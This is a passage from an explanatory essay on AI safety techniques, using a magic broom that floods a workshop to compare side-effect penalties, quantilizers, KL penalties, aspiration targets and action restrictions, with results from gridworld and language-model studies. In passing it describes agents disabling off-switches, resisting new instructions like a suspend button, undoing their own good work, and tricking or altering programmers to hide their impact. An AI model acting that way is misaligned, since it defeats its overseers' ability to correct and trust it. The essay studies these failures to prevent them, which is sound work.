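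They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot with an untrained network knows nothing about the world or its owner, and it will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward is much worse, because it will rearrange the world to suit a target that has nothing to do with what anyone wants. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its average true value falls below a threshold, v, which lies between these two cases. To stay above the threshold, the goal must satisfy:

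```
bits  ≥  (1/p) × D

D  =  v log(v/u)  +  (1 − v) log( (1 − v)/(1 − u) )
```

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the written one, roughly the number of bits the owner has conveyed about their preferences. Logarithms are base 2. u is slightly above the best average result from maximising a reward unrelated to the owner's, so it is close to 0 if arbitrary goals are disastrous.

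D reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. If v is 0.5 and u is 0.001, D is about 4 bits, and if u is one in a million, D is still only about 9 bits. The other factor, 1/p, can be far larger. A capable agent has some probability of being able to bring about each particular outcome, averaged over the ways the world might turn out to be, and p is the highest of these averages. If p is small, any single safe outcome the owner describes will probably be unattainable, so the owner needs to describe a long list of alternatives. If p is one in a million, multiplying by 1/p turns 4 bits into 4 million bits.

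In the paper's main example, an agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and an outcome is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues estimate that describing one such record could take terabytes, and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of them. The bound also applies to goals learned from human choices, where it sets a minimum size for the data set. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch a particular failure once someone has identified it, but there are too many possible failures to list. For the same reason, adding penalties for floods in one place after another doesn't protect the cauldron's owner.

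The proof assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one flooded workshop is bad would give no information about a workshop with one more puddle. Real preferences about such similar outcomes are related, so Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups. All the outcomes in a group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The bound has the same form, but p is now the probability of reaching any outcome in a group.

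They argue that p would remain tiny, on the assumption that similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That may hold for the energy grid, but it seems wrong for the cauldron. Countless outcomes belong to the group "full cauldron, dry workshop", and if one is out of reach, another is usually available. The group's p might be 0.99, which would reduce the requirement to about D, or a few bits. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a limited task needs an astronomically detailed goal. How much the owner must specify depends on how well the agent generalises from a few examples, which depends partly on what it already knows about people.

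Marklund and colleagues prove Goldilocks' law, as they call it, for goals that fall short. Their agent starts from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing, and a setting, λ, determines how far it may move from them in pursuit of the written goal. For any number of bits, however small, some goal of that size and some value of λ lead to a better result than the starting policies, provided those policies sometimes differ in how good they turn out to be. A poor proxy can therefore be useful when the agent's capability is limited, though the theorem doesn't guarantee a large gain.

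These results all concern a goal fixed before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the goal as the agent works, using the designer's feedback and answers to the agent's questions. The owner would then have to specify less in advance, but the agent would have to accept new instructions. A broom that maximises U_broom would resist them for the same reason it resists the suspend button.

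## Penalise side effects

An owner who can't list every place a flood might go could instead penalise change in general. MIRI's transcript of the Stanford talk gives the broom this goal:

```
U =   1 − Impact    if the cauldron is full
      0 − Impact    if the cauldron is empty
```

Impact measures how much else the broom changes while filling the cauldron. Gutters that carry the overflow to the cellar or the neighbour's house would raise it, even though the goal mentions neither place. Arbital's *Low impact* explains why penalising impact might be easier than listing bad effects. Which effects are bad depends on everything people value, but "change as little as possible" may be a simple idea that a machine could learn from a manageable number of examples.

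### How heavy the penalty should be

The owner has to choose a weight, w, for how much impact matters compared with a full cauldron. The broom's score is then its expected U_broom minus w times the impact. Suppose doing nothing (A) has an impact of 0, filling the cauldron and stopping (B) has an impact of 1, and pouring endlessly (C) has an impact of 20.

| Weight w | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Broom's choice |
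| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.999 | C |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.9899 | 0.997 | C |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.989 | 0.979 | B |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.49 | −9.001 | B |
| 1 | 0 | −0.01 | −19.001 | A |

B beats C when 19w exceeds 0.009, which happens when w is above about 0.0005. If w is above 0.99, the broom does nothing. Any weight between these two values gives the intended option. The top of that range is about 2,000 times the bottom, so the owner can be badly wrong about w and still get a full cauldron in a dry workshop.

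*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) suggests setting the penalty's weight cautiously, by lowering it until the agent does something useful. As the weight falls, the first option to beat doing nothing is the one with the most U_broom per unit of impact. That ratio is 0.99 for B and 0.05 for C, so B beats doing nothing long before C does.

This works only if the measure of impact is sound. If the broom could flood the workshop in a way that the measure scored at 0.9, that option would beat B at every weight.

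### Two attempts to define impact

Yudkowsky first tries penalising an action by the number of variables it affects in the agent's causal model of the world. This seems to work while the model is small. Then the agent learns Newton's law of gravitation, which implies that every particle it moves pulls on every other. In Yudkowsky's example, his hand accelerates the moon by roughly 10⁻³⁰ metres per second squared. B and C now affect every variable and receive the same penalty, so the broom prefers C again.

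The second attempt measures how far things move. It compares each variable x after action a with its value if the agent had done nothing (written Ø), and adds up the differences:

```
Impact(a)  =  Σ  || x_i after a  −  x_i after Ø ||
```

The moon hardly moves, so gravity no longer matters. But Yudkowsky names three other things that might go wrong.

An agent penalised for side effects might undo the good its task was meant to do. An agent told to cure cancer with the least impact would make sure the patients still died, because that keeps the death statistics the same as if it had done nothing. The broom might fill the cauldron and then stop its owner from making soup with the water, since there would have been no soup if the broom had done nothing.

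A side-effect penalty might also fail to stop an agent from rearranging chaotic systems. If the smallest disturbance completely changes next year's weather, every action moves all the air molecules, and the agent gets no extra penalty for moving them where it wants. Arbital gives the example of an agent deliberately causing a hurricane.

Finally, an agent might make everything within its reach look as if the agent had done nothing, for instance by tricking people. In Arbital's more extreme version, the agent alters its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had not acted.

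Measuring side effects by comparing probabilities instead of positions may partly solve the problem with chaos. According to *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, a philosophy paper on the butterfly effect, a tornado might not have happened if a butterfly had kept its wings still, yet the tornado's probability is the same either way. Such a measure would ignore the broom's ordinary movements but count a storm the broom steered on purpose. One concern raised on Arbital is that a similar proposal, which counts only foreseeable effects, might let an AI release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt.

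Separating the intended consequences from the rest is harder. If an AI paints every car pink, people will notice, and the owner doesn't want the AI to stop them from noticing. The owner could exempt everything that follows from the finished task, but then the AI could use pink paint that copies itself and spreads. Arbital suggests that telling these cases apart may require knowing what people value, which the general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

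### What to compare the world with

Researchers have tested several versions of "if the agent had done nothing" in gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time. An early forum post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, proposed comparing the actual world with one in which the AI didn't exist. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits the design of a penalty into two choices, which are the baseline state to compare with and the measure of how far the current state deviates from it.

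The simplest baseline for measuring side effects is the starting state. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. Eating the sushi would irreversibly change the starting state, so an agent penalised for such changes may take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

Comparing the outcome with a world where the agent never acted solves the sushi problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But in another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so saving it counts as a side effect. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt, a small-scale version of the offsetting in the cancer example.

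Krakovna and colleagues recommended a third baseline, stepwise inaction, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. The penalty must also cover later effects, because a vase that the agent has just placed on a belt is still whole one step later. The agent therefore simulates the future with and without its latest action, assuming in both cases that it does nothing afterwards.

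Two years later, much the same team found a drawback of stepwise inaction. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open a door to leave the house. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the default outcome is a broken vase, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. A broom that fills the cauldron from a tap would have the same problem, because once the tap is running, the default outcome is a flood.

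The 2020 paper therefore recommends running the do-nothing policy from the beginning of the task. That gives the agent a reason to close the door, but the same type of baseline led the agent to put the vase back on the belt. The agent should undo by-products of the task but not the effects the task was meant to achieve, and neither baseline distinguishes between them.

"Doing nothing" can be dangerous. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing. An agent driving the car would not be penalised for spilling coffee in it, because doing nothing would have caused a crash that spilt the coffee anyway.

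### Three measures of change

Relative reachability, the 2018 measure, counts the states that the agent can no longer reach:

```
R(x; y)  =  expected value of γ^N under the best policy
d        =  average over all states s of  max( R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0 )
```

N is the number of steps from state x to state y, and γ is a discount factor of 1 or slightly less. The penalty is d times a weight.

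Suppose the cauldron can be full or empty and the floor dry or ruined, which gives four states, and let γ be 1. Starting with an empty cauldron and a dry floor, the broom can reach all four. After B it can still reach all four, since it can empty the cauldron again, so B incurs no penalty. After C it can reach only the two with a ruined floor, so d is 0.5. Any weight above 0.018 makes the broom prefer B, and no weight makes it give up.

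If the broom could mop the floor dry, however, all four states would stay reachable and the flood would incur no penalty. Discounting states by how long they take to reach fixes this. With γ at 0.99, a state that takes 100 steps to reach counts as 0.37 instead of 1. But filling the cauldron now incurs a small penalty too, because emptying it takes time. Under the never-acted baseline, a small penalty of this sort was enough to make the agent put the vase back.

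The measure distinguishes large irreversible changes from small ones. In a third test, the agent had to push a box out of its way. The shortest route left the box stuck in a corner, and a slightly longer one left it movable. The agent could not return to the exact starting state after either route, so a penalty based only on returning there did not distinguish between them. The agent took the shorter route under that penalty but nearly always took the longer one with relative reachability.

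To get these results, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designer really wanted. The cauldron's owner couldn't choose a weight this way without such a score, and has none.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues' 2019 paper, replaces reachable states with goals:

```
penalty  =  Σ | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing) |
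scale    =  Σ   Q_i(s, do nothing)
reward   =  R(s, a)  −  λ × penalty / scale
```

Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still expect to collect for an auxiliary goal i after taking action a in situation s. The auxiliary goals can be random, and five were enough in one gridworld. Turner and colleagues reason that broken equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

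The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from avoiding being switched off, because an agent that stays on can do more than one that is off. Making a dozen extra brooms would also count as a large impact, because they would help with almost any goal.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds: the box in the corner, a person the agent might bump into, an off-switch it could disable, the vase on the belt, and a pallet moving towards a person, which the agent should not block. The full method got the best possible result in all five. Relative reachability failed on the off-switch and the vase when it used a baseline in which the agent had never acted and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues blame those two design choices and expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it uses their choices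 instead. A simpler version of their method, which didn't simulate the future, also disabled the off-switch.

When λ was above 1, the agent never reached its goal. Reaching it ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any of the auxiliary goals. The penalty then equals the scale, which leaves a negative reward of 1 − λ. The broom stops working at a weight of 0.99 for the same reason.

The future-tasks method, from the 2020 paper, rewards the agent for leaving the world fit for whatever task comes next. For a world without randomness, the bonus is:

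```
bonus  =  β × D × average over tasks i of  γ^max(N_i, N'_i)
```

N_i is the number of steps that task i would take from the agent's current state, and N'_i is the number from the baseline. β is the weight, and D is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that. Because the formula uses the larger number of steps, the agent gains nothing by making a task easier than it would be from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, without randomness, no policy earns a higher bonus than the baseline policy, so the bonus alone never gives the agent a reason to interfere.

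The table shows the average number of unwanted effects per episode. The vase here stands in the agent's path. In the coin game, the agent can reach the coins sooner by trapping boxes.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck | Boxes stuck in coin game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
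| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The exact method ran out of memory on a coin game with three boxes. The neural network could handle the game, causing about one side effect per episode instead of three.

### A larger test

In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. They called side effects a "large and unsolved problem" and wrote that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could apply them to worlds like this.

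*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports experiments in which agents earned rewards for building or removing certain patterns on a grid. The rewards did not depend on the fragile green cells elsewhere on the grid. The side-effect score measured how far the final arrangement of green cells differed from the one that would have developed without the agent. The table compares attainable utility preservation with the same training method without a penalty.

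| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that an agent must give up some reward to avoid side effects. That may be true of an agent that already plays perfectly, but these agents were still learning, and the penalty sometimes seemed to help them learn.

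Turner and colleagues also tried a crude penalty on every cell that differed from the starting state. It prevented more side effects than their method on two of the three tasks where little changed by itself, but the agent earned less reward. On the task with random new cells, the agent usually wandered about and earned no reward.

The method worked with a single auxiliary goal, which a small neural network produced from random exploration. The researchers were surprised that four or eight goals gave worse results, and they don't fully understand why one is enough. In tests on the levels the agents had trained on, side effects tended to increase with the number of different levels. When the researchers raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

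### Which failures the measures avoid

With the stepwise baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation stopped the agent from putting the vase back, so they avoid the first of Yudkowsky's failures, at least in that test. The future-tasks paper doesn't include the test with the vase on the belt. In a world without randomness, its bonus creates the same incentives as discounted relative reachability with a never-acted baseline, and the agent with that combination put the vase back in the 2018 experiments.

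For chaotic systems, attainable utility preservation has the best evidence, because it reduced side effects in SafeLife even when new cells appeared at random. It also makes sense in theory, because it penalises changes in what the agent can achieve. A breeze moves countless air molecules but hardly changes that, while a hurricane changes it a great deal. Relative reachability would work poorly if a state included the position of every molecule, since almost any action would make the exact states of the do-nothing world unreachable.

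None of these experiments tests whether an agent would make the world look untouched, because none of the simulated worlds contains a person it could fool. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent done nothing since the start of the task, the agent has a lasting reason to restore that world. The stepwise baseline removes that reason, but an agent might still prefer actions that nobody notices if being noticed would get it switched off.

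All three methods also have a weakness that Arbital credits the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with identifying. Suppose two brooms have the same task, and each will take over if the other stops. Each calculates that the workshop would have flooded even without it, so each concludes that it had almost no impact.

### Penalties for language-model agents

The three methods are difficult to apply outside small simulations. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, and attainable utility preservation has to learn how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language models by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models:

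```
choose the action a with the highest   U(a) − λ × Σ | q_i(a) − q_i(safe action) |
after each action, change λ by         η × (loss − target)
```

U(a) is the agent's own score for action a, q_i is overseer i's score, and the safe action is a cautious default such as doing nothing. The second line sets the weight λ automatically. If η is 0.1 and the owner will tolerate a violation in 10% of steps, each violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01.

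Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with annotations for harm, deception and other ethical violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. In one game, the violation rate was 21.5% without a penalty. With a target of 15%, it fell to 12.7% and the average reward stayed about the same. With a target of 5%, it fell to 6.2%, but the average reward dropped from 54.0 to 39.5. Sonnet itself judged what counted as a violation. In a second test, on coding tasks, violations also stayed close to the target, but fewer problems were solved.

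This is no longer a neutral measure of change, because the designers had to decide in advance what mattered, as an owner does when listing floods as something to avoid. Each overseer in the games looked for a particular kind of wrong, such as harm or dishonesty.

Overman and Bayati prove that violations eventually average no more than the target if the default action is harmless and every other action changes at least one overseer's score. They also assume that someone observes the loss after each action, though noisy or late reports weaken the guarantee only slightly.

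None of these papers reports a penalty of this kind in a deployed product. Overman and Bayati warn that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. Even when the method works as intended, an owner who sets the target at 1% may get a flood in one of every hundred fillings.

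## Limit how hard the agent tries

Penalties for flooding, or for change in general, alter what the broom is scored on. They don't fix the second fault in Mickey's program, that it always looks for a higher score. In MIRI's transcript of the Google talk, Soares says the owner wanted the broom to "not try too hard", even with plenty of resources left over. Researchers call this mild optimisation.

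### Why a score capped at 1 doesn't cap effort

No outcome scores more than 1 under U_broom, but the broom maximises the probability of a full cauldron, which a sensible agent never puts at exactly 1, if only because its eyes might be faulty. Although each further gain in probability is smaller than the last, the program has no penalty for effort, so a broom with spare resources keeps using them.

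Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the same point with paperclips. An agent that must make at least a million of them keeps making more, in case it has miscounted. Changing the goal to exactly a million stops the extra production but not the effort. The agent counts the paperclips again and again, inspects each one, and builds more computers to look for any way it might have failed.

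The cap has some use. However clever the broom becomes, it can't gain more than 0.01 by going beyond B (fill the cauldron and stop), so a deterrent worth more than 0.01 will keep it from doing so. If the broom earned a point per bucket, the owner would need a bigger deterrent every time it found a way to carry more water.

Soares adds that a system with a modest overall goal may contain parts that maximise something of their own, such as efficient use of memory. An owner who checks only the main goal would miss them.

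### Charge for every bucket

The simplest deterrent is a penalty for each bucket. Suppose B takes 20 buckets and leaves a 1% doubt about whether the cauldron is full, and each further bucket removes a hundredth of the remaining doubt. The first extra bucket then adds 0.0001 to the broom's score, before the penalty. With a penalty of 0.0002 per bucket, the broom stops at B, but with a penalty of 0.00001 it pours about 230 more, until the doubt is down to 0.1% and another bucket would no longer raise its score.

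So a penalty per bucket does limit effort, as long as the broom's effort goes into buckets. Suppose the broom could instead divert a stream through the window. This would flood the workshop and fill the cauldron with 99.9% probability. It uses no buckets, so it scores 0.999. The penalty of 0.0002 per bucket slightly lowers the score of B, the intended option, to 0.986, but doesn't affect the flood's score.

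The owner could also penalise the broom for using time, energy and money, but it would then favour plans that use up something else. An impact penalty is meant to cover everything at once, so it depends heavily on how impact is defined.

### Accept any plan that is good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold, and doesn't prefer plans that score further above it. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisfice" for this way of choosing.

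Plans B (0.99), C (endless pouring, 0.999) and D (pouring behind a barred door, 0.9999) all meet a threshold of 0.99. The satisficer has no preference among the three, so its choice depends on how it searches. It chooses B if it tries simple plans first, and D if it starts with the most reliable ones. If it picks one of the three at random, it floods the workshop two times out of three. Raising the threshold to 0.995 would rule out only B.

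A satisficer might also build a maximiser to do the job. When MIRI announced a 2016 paper by its researcher Jessica Taylor, it pointed out that maximising can be an extremely effective way to satisfice. Unlike a maximiser, a satisficer isn't driven to do this, but nothing in its rule discourages it.

### Sample from the better ordinary plans

Taylor's paper, *Quantilizers*, proposes an agent that favours high-scoring plans but can't stray far from ordinary ones. It works like this:

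1. The designer chooses a base distribution, which gives every plan a probability. It might reflect how likely a person would be to carry out each plan.
2. The agent ranks the plans by expected utility.
3. It keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, so that the plans it keeps have a total base probability of q.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

An agent could approximate a 10% quantilizer by drawing 1,000 plans from the base, scoring them all, and choosing one at random from the best 100. At q = 100% a quantilizer copies the base, and as q shrinks towards 0 it turns into a maximiser over the plans in the base.

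The guarantee takes two lines to derive. Write γ(a) for the base probability of plan a and Q(a) for the quantilizer's:

```
Q(a)  ≤  γ(a) / q          for every plan a

Σ Q(a) × harm(a)   ≤   (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × harm(a)
```

The plans the agent keeps have a total probability of q, so scaling them up to total 1 multiplies each plan's probability by 1/q. The other plans drop to 0. (If the cut falls within a tie or a single plan, any partly kept plan gets less than the full multiple.) No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Because harm is never negative, we can multiply both sides of the first line by each plan's harm and add up over all plans. This gives the second line, which means that expected harm is at most 1/q times what the base would cause.

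The owner doesn't have to say what the harm is, because the same inequality holds for floods, deaths and harms nobody has thought of, which no list of penalties can cover.

No other rule with this guarantee has a higher expected utility. If a rule made some plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution, the guarantee would fail when only that plan causes harm. So every plan has a maximum probability, and an agent maximizes expected utility by giving plans their maximum, starting with the best, until the probabilities add up to 1.

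Suppose people asked to fill the cauldron cause a flood 0.1% of the time. A 10% quantilizer then causes one at most 1% of the time. The table shows the worst case, in which the flooding plan ranks above all the others. In this illustrative base distribution, the flooding plan has a 99.9% chance of filling the cauldron, and the dry plans' chances are spread evenly between 80% and 99%. As before, a flood counts as a loss of 10 for the owner.

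| q | Chance of a full cauldron | Chance of a flood | Owner's expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (copy the base) | 89.5% | 0.1% | 0.885 |
| 50% | 94.3% | 0.2% | 0.923 |
| 33% | 95.9% | 0.3% | 0.929 |
| 10% | 98.1% | 1% | 0.881 |
| 1% | 99.0% | 10% | −0.010 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 100% | −9.001 |

The owner does best with q at about a third. At 10%, the owner would do slightly better with a broom that just copied people, because the extra floods outweigh the extra full cauldrons. But to find the best q, the owner has to know roughly how often the base does harm and how bad that harm is.

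Quantilizers work best when bad plans are extremely rare in the base. Cross and colleagues recommend them as a way to limit optimisation pressure, and give the example of a railway junction with 20 switches, where the agent wrongly places the highest value on the one setting that causes a crash. A maximiser will always choose that setting, whereas a 10% quantilizer that starts from all 1,048,576 settings with equal probability will choose it about once in 105,000 tries.

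Quantilizers may also avoid the problem of satisficers building maximisers. If people would hardly ever hand the job to a maximiser, a quantilizer will hardly ever do so either.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee also makes the broom less inventive. If only one person in a million would think of a float valve, a 10% quantilizer will use one at most once in 100,000 fillings, even though it is the best plan available. The broom will never use a plan that nobody would think of.

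The guarantee is also useless when plans from the base cause too much harm. If a tenth of ordinary plans flood the workshop and those plans score highest, a 10% quantilizer floods it every time. Any agent that prefers high scores has the same problem when scoring well requires doing damage.

Repeated decisions are harder to handle. If the broom quantilizes two decisions separately at 10%, a particular pair of choices can become 100 times as likely as in the base distribution. With three decisions the factor can reach 1,000, enough to make a sequence with a 0.1% probability nearly certain. This is a problem when individually harmless steps combine to cause harm, but not when the harm from each decision just adds up, because the limit on each decision still holds.

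A trading agent might buy or sell one share each minute, with both equally likely in the base distribution. Another computer records the trades as 0s and 1s and eventually runs the record as a program. No single trade becomes more than twice as likely as in the base, yet the agent could write any program. The broom could avoid this by quantilizing its entire plan at once, but it would have to settle every step in advance.

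A base can also look safer than it is because its good effects hide its bad ones. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formula that shows how much this matters:

```
owner's expected score   ≥   E[U]  −  k/q  −  c (1 − q)/q
```

Each plan has an omitted score, the total for everything the owner cares about but left out of U. The average omitted score in the base is at least −k, and no plan's omitted score is above c.

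In the table, k is 0.01 and c is 0, so at q = 10% the owner is guaranteed 0.981 − 0.1 = 0.881. But Soares's U_human also gives 0.2 if the scene is funny, so c is 0.2 and the guarantee falls by 1.8, to about −0.92. Suppose the 90% of plans that the broom discards are all funny. The top tenth could then have an average omitted score of −1.9, while the average for the whole base would still be −0.01. So even if ordinary attempts turn out all right on average, the owner can't infer that harm is rare.

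Carey proves that quantilizing has the best guarantee only if the omitted score has an upper limit but no lower one. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, the owner should choose either pure maximising or pure imitation. If it has neither limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

### Quantilizers in three simulations

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks where maximising a proxy goes wrong. People had demonstrated each task, and the quantilizers imitated the demonstrations that scored highest on the proxy.

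| Task | Proxy | True goal | What the maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with plain imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car in a valley | Distance to the right | Finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopping robot | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 1%, otherwise about the same |
| Video pinball | Game score | Game score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

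Quantilizers beat the maximiser in all three tasks, but plain imitation was as good or better in most cases. The results also didn't follow the theory. Only pinball met the conditions for a guarantee, but the clear success was the hopping robot. Carey suggests that practice may differ from theory because the agents had only a sample of the base distribution and because neural networks only approximated the quantilizer.

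These were small experiments with small networks, so they are weak evidence either way about more capable systems. The wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Penalties for straying from a base model

Some common methods for language models have a similar effect, though. Picking the best of n answers gives the same kind of guarantee, with n in place of 1/q. An answer can't be picked unless the model produces it, and the chance of producing a particular answer in n tries is at most n times the chance in one. If the model gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, the best of 10 is harmful at most 1% of the time.

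Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, the network as it was before this training. In their version, the agent chooses the mixture of plans P that maximises:

```
λ × E[ proxy score under P ]   −   KL( P, base )
```

KL is the divergence Gao and colleagues used to measure how far a choice of answers had moved. The solution multiplies each plan's base probability by e^(λ × its score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger λ means more optimisation pressure.

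With the base from the quantilizer table, the penalised agent causes a flood 0.24% of the time at λ = 10, 4.5% at λ = 100 and 99.9% at λ = 1,000. At λ = 100 the cauldron ends up full 98.1% of the time, the same as with a 10% quantilizer, but the quantilizer causes a flood only 1% of the time. This is because a quantilizer favours all the plans above its cut equally, while the penalised agent favours the highest-scoring plans most, and in this example those plans cause the flood.

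The cap on U_broom helps here because it keeps the flooding plan from scoring much more than the best dry one. Without a cap, e^(λ × score) has no limit either. If the proxy has the kind of heavy-tailed error that Kwa and colleagues studied, an agent can get a huge score with almost no penalty by making a few absurd plans slightly more likely.

The evidence on when such penalties work is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that one such penalty acted much like stopping training early. It didn't measurably improve the gold score the model reached at a given distance from its starting point. An owner may still find the penalty useful for limiting how far the model moves from that point, but will need a trusted measure to decide how strong to make it.

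The choice of penalty also matters. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares the usual penalty, on how much the agent's choice of actions differs from the base policy's, with one on how much the situations it ends up in differ. The second did better in four settings, including language-model training. This fits the broom example, where leaving a tap on is a tiny change in behaviour but puts the room in a state that the base policy would almost never produce.

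Both kinds of penalty rely on a decent base and a proxy that roughly tracks the true goal in ordinary cases. They also limit what the agent can achieve. Marklund and colleagues describe reducing the risk without giving up capability as an important open problem.

### Aim for a target instead of a maximum

An owner could also have the agent aim for a particular expected score. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) work out such a design in *Non-maximizing Policies that Fulfill Multi-criterion Aspirations in Expectation*. The owner sets an aspiration, a range of acceptable values for the expected total of one or more measures. The agent must act so that the expected total falls within the range, and after each step it sets itself a new aspiration that it can still meet. A broom that has to bring 100 litres and has already brought 60 aims for 40 more.

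Setting an exact aspiration for U_broom deals with the second fault. If the aspiration is 0.99, B meets it and C and D score too high, so the broom has no reason to push the probability any further.

A gamble can also meet the target. The broom could pour endlessly with probability 0.991 and do nothing otherwise, which gives an expected score of 0.99 and nearly always floods the workshop. The target alone can't distinguish this gamble from B. Dima and colleagues apply further safety criteria to choose among the acceptable plans, steering the agent towards more cautious behaviour. For example, the broom's owner might add a rule against unnecessary randomness. The plan the broom picks then depends on how good these criteria are, just as it would depend on how good an impact penalty was.

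Current language models don't calculate expected scores in this way, but people can give them targets in words. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, could keep a quantity near a target. At each step the model chose how much of a resource to consume. Consumption raised the quantity, and random fluctuations then moved it up or down. Each test had 10 runs of 100 steps.

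With one target, both models mostly succeeded. With two independent targets of 100, both models sometimes let one level climb far past its target while keeping the other under control. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini began increasing its consumption of the second resource at step 31, from 15 units to 20, then 25, and so on with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units at a time, and the level was 10,984 above the target. In another run it kept both levels under control for about 40 steps before one began to drift, eventually reaching 232 above its target.

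When a level was too high, the right response was to consume nothing and wait. The models did this when they had one target but often did not when they had two.

In a related test, the models collected two goods. Each additional unit of a good was worth less than the one before, so it was best to collect a balance of both. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku kept the two balanced at first, but took only the first good from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. An explicit hint to keep the two in balance improved the results but didn't prevent such failures.

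Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models resemble runaway optimisers, but their resemblance to the broom is superficial. The broom keeps pouring because each bucket makes success slightly more likely, while a model that consumes 325 units when it is already 10,000 over its target is doing worse by its stated goal. They suggest, among other explanations, that a model may start copying the pattern of its recent actions. That would fit the steady increases of five units at a time, and it would mean that the model is failing to follow the goal, rather than that the goal itself is faulty.

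It's also hard to tell how common the failures are. Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected runs to illustrate them and reported no overall scores, and both models are far behind those in use in late 2026. Still, several runs went wrong only after dozens of good steps, and long before the models ran out of room for the conversation. A short test of the same models, or a test with only one target, would probably have found nothing wrong.

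## Restrict the options

The owner could limit what the broom can do instead of changing its goal or how hard it tries. U_broom is safe as long as the broom can only do nothing (A) or fill the cauldron and stop (B), and cannot pour endlessly (C) or pour behind a barred door (D).

But the owner also loses something whenever they remove a useful option. Economists have studied this trade-off since 1977, when Bengt Holmstrom asked how much freedom to give an agent who knows more than its employer but wants something slightly different. In this problem, the employer can't pay or fine the agent and can only choose which actions to allow.

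### How much freedom to give

Suppose the right amount of water depends on how many people are coming to supper. That amount can be anything from 0 (an empty cauldron) to 1 (a full one), and every amount is equally likely. The broom knows how many guests to expect and the owner doesn't. The broom always wants to pour b more than the right amount. The owner's loss is the square of the difference between the amount poured and the right amount.

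If b is 0.3 and the owner sets no cap, the broom always pours 0.3 too much, for a loss of 0.09. The owner could ignore what the broom knows and always order half a cauldron, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. A cap gives a lower average loss than either.

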